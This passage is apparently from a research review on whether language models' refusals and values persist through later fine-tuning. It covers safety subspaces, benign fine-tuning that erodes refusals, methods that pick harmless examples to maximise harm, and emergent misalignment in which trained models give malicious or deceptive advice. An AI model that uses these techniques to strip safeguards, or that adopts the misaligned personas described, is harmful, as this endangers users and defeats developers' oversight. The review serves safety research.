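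The evidence is stronger for the first step than for the second. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same gap in the middle layers of every aligned model it covers. Li, Su and colleagues also found the gap with ten sets of questions, but could not reproduce the scaling step or get the same band from three different datasets. Researchers also disagree about whether freezing the band protects refusals.

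According to Baek's slides, the gap was missing from the pre-trained versions of these models. This is compatible with the probes that worked without alignment training, because a probe can pick out one informative direction and ignore the rest, while the similarity test compares whole activations. Pre-training may create a faint distinction that alignment training then makes much larger.

### Splitting updates into directions

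Subtracting a model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards shows how the training changed them. Some proposed defences treat the main directions of this difference as the model's safety subspace and use them to filter later updates. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether these directions are specific to safety. They used five open models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, 3B and 7B.

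Their first candidate subspace came from the developer's whole alignment update, Δ_A = W_A − W₀, where W₀ is a weight matrix after pre-training and W_A is the same matrix in the aligned model. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they made a second candidate by fine-tuning base models only on safe responses. Singular value decomposition then writes each update as

Δ = UΣVᵀ

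The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal entries of Σ give the size of the update along each, in descending order. The first k columns, U_k, span the candidate safety subspace. The projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ splits a later fine-tuning update, Δ_T, into a part inside this subspace, P_kΔ_T, and a part outside it, Δ_T − P_kΔ_T.

Suppose a model had only two weights and alignment training had moved them mainly along u = (0.6, 0.8). Training on maths problems then produces the update g = (2, 1). Since u · g = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, the inside part of the update, which lies along u, is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). The outside part is the remainder, (0.8, −0.6). Their squared lengths are 4 and 1, so 80% of the update's "energy", or squared length, is inside. A defence that drops the inside part makes sense only if that part contains the damage to safety and the outside part contains most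 of the improvement at maths.

**Keeping only the inside part.** In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harful question-and-answer pairs. They applied only the inside part of each update. They measured accuracy on school maths problems, and had GPT-4o-mini rate responses to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they projected the updates onto directions drawn at random from the same decomposition ("Random-K") and onto the top directions of a random matrix ("Random").

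The maths and harmful updates had about the same share of their energy inside the subspace, and the controls captured just as much. The effects on behaviour did differ, as the results for a quarter of the directions show:

| Part of the update applied | Qwen 1.5B maths | Qwen 1.5B harm | Llama 2 7B maths | Llama 2 7B harm | Qwen 7B maths | Qwen 7B harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 | 0.20 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 1.30 |
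| Top quarter | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.24 | 2.34 | 0.74 | 1.56 |
| Random-K quarter | 0.50 | 1.66 | 0.23 | 1.91 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| Random quarter | 0.50 | 1.65 | 0.23 | 1.91 | 0.75 | 1.40 |
| All | 0.61 | 2.09 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 0.81 | 2.12 |

In the smallest Qwen model, the top quarter of directions produced 43% of the full gain in maths and 46% of the full increase in harm. In Llama 2, the figures were 40% and 36%. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being taught. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this conclusion less well, since the top quarter produced about a third of the increase in harm and none of the maths gain. But its full maths gain was only 0.07, so small measurement errors matter a great deal.

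The second experiment was closer to what a defence would have to do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace. As they removed more directions, maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top alignment directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but lowered maths accuracy more.

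**Comparing the updates with each other.** The alignment directions might simply have been the wrong place to look. The third experiment therefore compared the main directions of the maths, harmful and alignment updates. For two single directions, the overlap measure is the square of the cosine of the angle between them, so u = (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) would score 0.36. For larger subspaces with perpendicular unit bases Q₁ and Q₂, of dimensions k₁ and k₂, it is

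overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure runs from 0 to 1, and random subspaces of a d-dimensional space score max(k₁, k₂)/d on average.

If a safety subspace existed, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since one strengthens refusal and the other weakens it. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the maths and harmful updates overlapped most. With the narrower safety training, the maths and safety updates overlapped most. The large overlap between the maths and harmful updates could be partly because both began from the same aligned model and used the same training settings.

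**Comparing activations.** In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues fed models 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 from each of two harmful collections, then compared the main directions of the activations. The directions for the two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for maths. This is only limited evidence against separation, because harmful and harmless prompts can share their main directions and still differ in average position along one of them. Similarly, children's and adults' heights vary along the same axis, but height still separates most children from most adults. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of difference in average position.

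Several checks supported the weight results. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model for safety with a different method, direct preference optimisation, and when they projected one layer at a time. Projection barely changed general knowledge scores or refusals of harmless requests, so the models had not simply become incompetent or started refusing everything.

The study tests only linear subspaces in models with at most 7 billion parameters, and it measures safety by whether models respond harmfully to harmful requests. Its tests could miss a nonlinear separation between safety and other learning, and much larger models might be organised differently. Within those limits, the results make it doubtful that a developer can preserve refusals by keeping updates out of the main directions of alignment training.

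### Looking for cleaner features

A direction in the raw activations may mix several concepts because a model represents more concepts than it has activation numbers. Each number then helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. For each feature, the autoencoder stores a direction in the original activation space.

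Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, claim that safety directions become easy to separate in the feature space of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their method, SAILS, picks the features whose average activity differs most between safe and unsafe responses. It combines their directions into a subspace and uses that to initialise one of the two matrices in a LoRA adapter, which is then trained on examples of safe behaviour. On Gemma-2-9B, SAILS reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than full fine-tuning, while changing only 0.19% of the parameters.

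Wang and colleagues also offer a proof. If safety involves r separate concepts, subtracting average activations finds only one direction and misses the other r − 1, which gives an error of √(r − 1), or 2 for five concepts. The autoencoder method's error can be as small as one likes if its features are clean enough.

The proof assumes that each concept has its own feature, with little interference from others, and that concepts irrelevant to safety do not differ on average between safe and unsafe responses, so it already assumes much of the separation in question. In practice, refusals tend to be shorter and more apologetic than harmful answers, so features for length and tone could end up in the "safety" subspace. The √(r − 1) error also applies only to a method that returns a single direction, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues tested subspaces with many directions.

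The two studies' experimental results don't conflict. Wang and colleagues found good directions to start from when teaching a model to refuse, but did not show that training on maths or new facts would leave those directions unaffected. The disagreement is over whether any linear subspace is specific to safety, since the SAILS subspace is linear and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test it. One could test this directly by projecting the updates from maths training and harmful training onto the SAILS directions, then checking whether removing those components reduces harm while preserving maths ability.

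### Directions for character traits

A model's values include tendencies broader than refusal, such as whether it flatters people or tries to hurt them. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that track such traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to models without alignment training.

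To find a vector for "evil", they prompt the model to continue a text about a character who wants to cause harm, and then one about a harmless character. A second model scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard those that fail either test. They average the activations at one layer over the words of the remaining continuations and subtract:

v = h̄(evil) − h̄(harmless)

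To check that v affects behaviour, they add it to the activations while the model writes:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, so c sets the size of the push as a fraction of that length. If v works, the model's answers to neutral questions become more malicious. Other researchers use persona vectors to screen training data and to watch for drift.

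Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) in 17 published checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B. They found usable vectors within the first 0.22% of pre-training. The vectors may exist even earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherently. The traits developed at different rates, and humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors were already present in the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pre-training.

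Vectors from early checkpoints were rough, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final versions. That is still far higher than two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have. These early vectors could steer the finished OLMo-3 chat model even after its alignment training. Results were more mixed in Apertus, where most of the early "evil" vectors had almost no effect on the chat model.

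Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that alignment training adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits that it could already represent. A model can represent an outlook without adopting it, so the direction for "evil" may be partly knowledge about evil characters. This direction forms while the model is learning about everything else. Developers want to hold constant how far the model acts on that knowledge, and the direction's existence does not show whether new facts can change this.

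### Locating a behaviour and isolating it

Li, Su and colleagues propose three requirements for a safety region. Changing the region should change the model's safety, the change should not affect other abilities, and searches that use different data should find the same region. The early work mostly addressed the first two. Even a region that met all three might not be enough for a model that keeps learning, because training outside the region could still change how the model behaves.

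Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five steps to commit fraud. The model has to understand that the request is for instructions, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and write a refusal. Deleting the 3% of weights they isolated breaks this process, but the process also needs many of the other 97%, which training on new material would change.

A direction that controls refusal in a fixed model may also stop controlling it once the weights change. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering works on a given checkpoint, but they reject the inference that there is a stable subspace used only for safety. Research on facts has found a similar limitation. Lee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, who found that the layer where a tracing method locates a fact is not the best layer for editing it.

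If a model's values are isolated, they should stay the same when the rest of the model changes. Testing this means training the model on new material and then checking whether it still refuses the requests it refused before.

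## Experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety behaviour

Most research on this question starts from an experiment that Qi, Zeng and colleagues describe in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on the kind of data an ordinary customer might use. Both models had refused nearly all harmful requests beforehand. The datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, which pair everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains instructions about images. Such fine-tuning is called benign because the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken the model's safety.

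Qi and colleagues gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the share of responses that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
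| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Each model was trained on its data only once, and the Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

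### Newer models and gentler training

Later experiments have found anything from almost no loss of safety behaviour to near-total loss, even with the same model and similar data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 random Alpaca examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra refusal training beforehand lowered both models' rates to 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 examples then raised them to between 60% and 86%.

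In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on 100 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Its average harm score on a five-point scale was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after. In their main comparison, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and this model all scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same requests after training on ordinary Alpaca data.

The two teams used different test requests, but the training method probably matters more. Guo and colleagues changed every weight, using the larger step size that Qi and colleagues had found more damaging. Wang and colleagues used LoRA for their 100-example run. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA, Llama's rate was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before any training, but 44.8% after 5,000.

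Guo and colleagues' harsher training also damaged the models' general ability, not just their refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen is better evidence that safety is unusually fragile, because after 100 examples it lost less than five points on the exam while its rate of harmful answers rose by 56 points.

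LoRA does not protect every model. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 100 school maths problems. With LoRA, Qwen3-1.7B's harm score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama-3.2-3B's stayed at about 1.1. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on selected harmless recordings raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from single digits to as much as 87%.

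### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Perhaps a few harmless examples happen to push the weights the same way that harmful ones would. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, turned this idea into a method for ranking examples. If a model takes one small training step on an example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

η ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where η is the step size. Suppose z is a list of party ideas and z′ is a harmful answer. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and training on the party ideas makes the harmful answer more likely.

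He and colleagues ranked harmless training examples by how much closer each one's gradient was to the average gradient of ten harmful answers than to that of ten safe responses to the same requests. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 13% of test requests. Training on the 100 top-ranked examples instead resulted in 66.5%, about the same as training on 100 openly harmful examples, while the 100 lowest-ranked resulted in 3.8%. The ranking worked less well on Dolly, where the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%), although the results varied widely between runs.

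Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. Luxi He and colleagues therefore took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, often just by putting "1." at the front. Training on the rewritten examples instead of the originals raised the rate of harmful answers from 13% to 55.5%. The subject matter was the same, so the format must have caused the increase. A model that has learned to begin with "1." may be less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

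This fits a wider suspicion that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a response. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes training models to stay aligned over 10 to 20 tokens instead. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other proposed causes, including a tendency for models to revert towards their pre-trained state and similarity between the new data and the alignment data. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory that also includes this similarity, along with the overlap between contexts and the shape of the alignment loss.

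Gradient similarity can't fully explain why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. He et al. found that the gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from those of harmful examples, with an average cosine similarity of −0.04. A first training step on such data should make harmful answers slightly less likely, yet after fine-tuning the model gave them 13% of the time.

Guo and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the examples that conflicted least with safety. The model gave harmful answers 53% of the time when He and colleagues' ranking was used to select the examples, 67% with a second ranking method, and 76% with random examples. Guo and colleagues describe the damage from random, high-conflict and low-conflict examples as comparable, but they give figures only for the random and low-conflict sets, and the low-conflict sets did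 less damage in five of six comparisons. Their results show that conflicting examples make the damage worse, so avoiding them could help, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

### Knowledge that survives when behaviour fails

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on 100 new examples often doesn't erase what a model learned from many thousands, even when its performance drops. In this account, performance depends on the model's underlying knowledge and on "task alignment", its ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. New training can disrupt task alignment while leaving the knowledge mostly intact.

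To separate the two, they invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a new model on plain statements about 100,000 of these people, then trained it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

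Zheng and colleagues then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% when they waited until the end of the new training to do this. The retraining could not have taught the model the birthdays it was tested on, so the model must have kept them all along.

The paper's safety experiment is less conclusive. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent", so the fine-tuning was not harmless. The model's safety score fell from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. A model can't guess an invented person's birthday, but it can easily learn from ten examples to say "I can't help with that", so the recovery doesn't prove that the old refusal behaviour was still there.

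Zheng and colleagues traced the problem to the bottom layers, those nearest the input, and froze them. This raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, while the model still learned over 99% of the new answers. Keeping a fifth of the old data in the training worked better, giving 77% accuracy on the original people. In the safety experiment, freezing the bottom six layers cut the rate of successful harmful requests from 99.8% to about 1%, but freezing only three left it at 80%. Freezing can also interfere with learning. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned ten successive batches of facts, its recall score was 62% with no frozen layers and 51% with six. Freezing one layer after the first batch raised the score to 71%.

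### A failure in the last layers

Guo and colleagues agree that much of the safety knowledge survives benign fine-tuning, but they place the failure at the other end of the network, in the last few layers. In their view, a model learns to represent harmful content during pre-training, and alignment training teaches it to "route" those representations to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning disrupts this routing.

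Guo and colleagues read each layer's activations as if they were the final output, and compared the scores of the most likely refusal word and the most likely compliant word. In the aligned model, the refusal word scored higher in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose with depth, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

They also copied activations from the aligned model into the damaged one. Copying the last layer's activations restored 97% of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the last layer the model does almost nothing except convert activations into word scores. Copying that layer would therefore carry over most of the aligned model's answer, wherever the damage began. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests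 that the later layers also contribute to the damage. Lee and colleagues, in contrast, restored refusals by copying activations from the middle of a Llama model, but they had damaged it with harmful examples.

Like Zheng and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found that safety was easy to restore. Ten safety examples returned the rate of harmful answers to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. However, a model that refused everything would also score 0%, and the multiple-choice and yes/no tests they used to check general abilities would not detect this. Making one damaged model start its answers with "I'm sorry" cut its rate of harmful answers from 86% to 35% without any training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge was intact, but a refusal naturally follows an apology even in a model that has had no safety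 training.

The disagreement about layers may arise partly because Zheng and colleagues mostly studied a small model's recall of invented facts, while Guo and colleagues studied refusals in chat models. A change in the bottom layers could also show up most clearly at the top, since each layer works on the output of the one below.

### How an update could bend towards safety

Springer and colleagues offer a theory in which the trouble comes from gradient descent itself. They define an alignment skill, such as refusing, by a set of prompts and ideal responses. A model loses the skill to the extent that those responses become less probable. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the loss of skill is approximately

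½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's response probabilities react to a change in each direction:

F = E[s sᵀ], where s = ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and E is an average over the skill's prompts and the model's responses. Suppose there were only two directions, with sensitivities of 100 and 0.01. A move of 0.1 along the first would have an effect of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while the same move along the second would have an effect of 0.00005.

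If just a few directions are sensitive, a random update should almost miss them. In a model with a billion weights, a random direction has on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length inside a given 100-dimensional subspace. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning can start out missing the sensitive directions and still end up in them. Their Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

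- **Low-rank sensitivity.** The d most sensitive directions each have a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all the others add up to almost nothing.
- **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component in those directions. If P projects onto them, ‖Pg‖ is at most a small number ε.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a minimum rate γ, so ‖F^½ P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

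The matrix ∇g contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, and (∇g)g describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. After a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g)g

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second does not.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal. Suppose both weights start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is L = −a − ab, and refusal depends only on b, falling by ½ × 100 × b² as b moves away from zero. At the start, changing b has no effect on the loss, so the first step changes only a. Once a is above zero, raising b also lowers the loss, so training starts to raise b. After a short training time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2. At t = 0.1, b is about 0.005 and refusal has fallen by about 0.00125. At t = 0.2, b is about 0.02 and refusal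 has fallen by about 0.02, which is 16 times as much.

The theory predicts that damage follows a fourth-power law early in training, because movement into the sensitive directions grows with the square of time and damage grows with the square of that movement. Doubling the training time in this period therefore multiplies the predicted damage by 16, so refusals could seem stable for a while and then fail quickly.

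### How well the theory holds up

The theory assumes that the starting model is optimal for every alignment skill, so its response probabilities exactly match the ideal. Real models don't meet this assumption. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 6% of Guo and colleagues' requests before any fine-tuning, and gentle training reduced the rate. If a model can still improve, a small update might make it safer or less safe in proportion to the update's size, and that change could outweigh the effects the theory describes. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still rules out small updates that improve the skill in proportion to the update's size.

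The law also applies only to early training, for an unspecified length of time, and its proof has a gap. The formula for the damage has an error that can be as large as a constant times t³. The proof drops this error but keeps a term in t⁴, even though t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The two-weight example has no such error, so the law can hold in particular cases, but the published proof does not establish it in general.

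It is also unclear whether real updates start out orthogonal to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of maths and alignment updates overlapped more than chance would predict. If the first gradient already overlaps substantially with the sensitive directions, then by Springer and colleagues' analysis, damage begins at once and grows with the square of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 4 instead of 16. Measuring safety at many points early in training could distinguish the two cases, but Springer and colleagues did not report such a test.

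Their experiments addressed other parts of the theory. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated. An estimate from 100 responses can't have more than 100 sensitive directions, so some of this concentration was guaranteed. Guo and colleagues' comparison of safety and science questions is more useful because they used 100 inputs for each. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity of the top 64 directions for safety, and 27% for science.

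Springer and colleagues also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score mostly separated dangerous datasets from benign ones, but it missed the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues' method had selected. With LoRA, the score did not clearly separate the datasets. Springer and colleagues describe the overlap for benign data as much lower, yet training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harm score to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 produced by training on bad medical advice. The overlap score also leaves out curvature, which they say would take too much computation to calculate, so the theory's central mechanism remains untested in a language model.

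Sensitivity may change during training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Guo and colleagues' estimate of sensitivity for one matrix in the last layer rose 11-fold for safety and only 1.2-fold for science questions. They attribute the lost refusals to this rise, but the rise could be partly a result of the lost refusals. Their estimate uses gradients on fixed refusal texts, and these gradients tend to grow when a model assigns refusals a lower probability. This effect would not explain why the increase was confined to the last layers.

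Springer and colleagues conclude that defences which steer updates away from sensitive directions give only temporary protection. But their main theorem describes training without such a defence. In the two-weight example, a developer who removed the b part of every update would keep b at zero, whatever the curvature. The defence would fail if the sensitive directions changed during training and the developer kept protecting the old ones.

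### Learning facts and learning to comply

Like most of the searches inside models, these experiments mainly measure refusal, so changes in honesty, opinion or character call for different tests.

Training data is a larger difference between these experiments and learning in deployment. Almost every example in Alpaca or Dolly shows an assistant doing what someone asked. A model trained on them may learn some facts, but it is also trained to comply, and He and colleagues' rewritten lists show how much the form of an answer can matter. A coding assistant trained on a software library's release notes would get much less training in compliance.

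Zheng and colleagues came closer to testing plain facts, since their model first learned about invented people from simple statements. But it learned about a later group of them through questions and answers, and the researchers measured recall instead of refusals. A more direct experiment would train an aligned chat model only on plain statements about invented people, then check whether it still refused harmful requests. Training another copy of the same model on Alpaca with the same settings would help show how much of the damage comes from learning to comply and how much from changing the weights at all.

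## Experiments in which training on facts or skills changed opinions and character

A model can keep refusing harmful requests while its opinions or character change. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that learned, while playing an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, to react like someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being unlovable. With a standard assistant's instructions, or with none, the models still showed the belief at 44% to 88% of its original strength. They refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests throughout.

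Few researchers have taught a model true facts and then asked it about other subjects. Most have used code with security holes, outdated names, slanted answers or falsehoods, which a careful developer would try to keep out of the training data. Their experiments still suggest how training on one subject can change a model's character in general.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained unrequested security flaws. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained this way gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when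 the data presented insecure code as educational. The educational version also taught the model to write insecure code, so the skill alone can't have caused the misalignment.

Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, which they defined as showing an intent to harm or control people, or promoting illegal or unethical acts. For instance, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on the correct answers did not make it misaligned.

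*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three other models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, gave misaligned answers between 27% and 35% of the time when asked about other subjects. Such rates depend heavily on how the answers are graded. In *Position*, a critique of this kind of research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different AI judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%.

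The spread from one subject to another is surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice and on flattery under many different settings. If p_in is the share of unsafe answers in the subject a model trained on, and p_out is the share in another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For a given pair of subjects, much the same α and β fitted all five models. Lower learning rates or shorter training reduced the spread mainly by teaching the behaviour less well in the first place. Flattery spread almost completely, so that models flattered users about as often on new subjects as on the one they had trained on.

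### Outdated names and the inferred speaker

Training a model on harmless but outdated facts can change how it answers unrelated questions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes over 208 examples. Each example asked for a bird species and answered with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38 and listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

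Another model trained by Betley and colleagues learned to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Analysis with a sparse autoencoder showed that the training had strengthened features related to Israel in general, but not those related to Israeli food. The dish experiment is closer to a change in values than the bird experiment, where the model was mostly mistaken about the date. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on open models, so the effects are not limited to GPT-4.1.

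Their explanation is that training leads a model to answer as the kind of speaker who would have produced the data. They use Bayes' rule, treating the training data as evidence about the speaker. Suppose a modern assistant would give an outdated bird name once in 100 answers, and a 19th-century speaker would give one half the time. Ten outdated names in a row would favour the 19th-century speaker by a factor of 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, which would outweigh almost any initial presumption that the speaker is modern. But someone who belongs to the 19th century in every respect would give the same names as someone who does so only when naming birds, so the choice between them depends on the prior, meaning how probable each kind of speaker was before the training.

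Betley and colleagues suggest that the prior favours a model that always speaks as if in the 19th century, because the pre-training text contains many 19th-century speakers and nobody who speaks that way only when naming birds. They also cite work by Turner and colleagues on harmful medical advice, which found that, at the same level of training performance, a model needed larger weights to misbehave only in medicine than to misbehave generally.

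The account fits the insecure-code experiments well. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but someone who writes the same flaws for a class is probably a teacher. Models' internal features also provide some evidence for the account. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment of the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villainous characters and domination.

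If the account is right, how new material affects a model's character depends on who would plausibly have written it. Release notes for a software library suggest a competent technical writer, who is fairly similar to the assistant the developer already has.

### Defensible answers with a slant

A speaker's politics can show in answers that contain nothing false or offensive. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each of 200 economics questions, with every answer in dry academic prose. On the best tax base, for instance, the right-leaning answer stressed the cost of taxing capital and profits, the left-leaning answer stressed the concentration of wealth, and the balanced answer weighed efficiency against fairness. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers.

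They then tested the models with 170 prompts, half designed to draw out hard-right views and half hard-left views. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Many of these prompts pushed the models towards extreme answers, so the researchers also asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts | Extreme answers to open questions |
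|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Right-coded musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |

Training on the balanced answers raised the score on the hard-right prompts as much as training on the right-leaning ones did, so the slant can't explain that rise. It may instead come from an academic style of taking any premise seriously. The open questions are better evidence of the slant's effect, since only training on the right-leaning economics answers led to many extreme replies. One attributed remaining racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences.

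Less extreme opinions also shifted. Across ten subjects including criminal justice and the environment, the right-leaning model moved an average of 0.19 to the right on the judge's scale, and the left-leaning model moved 0.17 to the left. Answers on topics such as jigsaw puzzles barely changed. Training on fifty answers written as ordinary workplace guidance that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved the model 0.15 to the left. A smaller model, Gemma-3 12B, moved in the same directions but by less.

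Even the model trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. Graham and colleagues infer that balanced economics has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. If GPT-4.1 originally leaned left, as many language models do, training on balanced answers may have moved it towards the centre, in which case a developer trying to be neutral would have changed the model's opinions.

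### Results that fit the account less well

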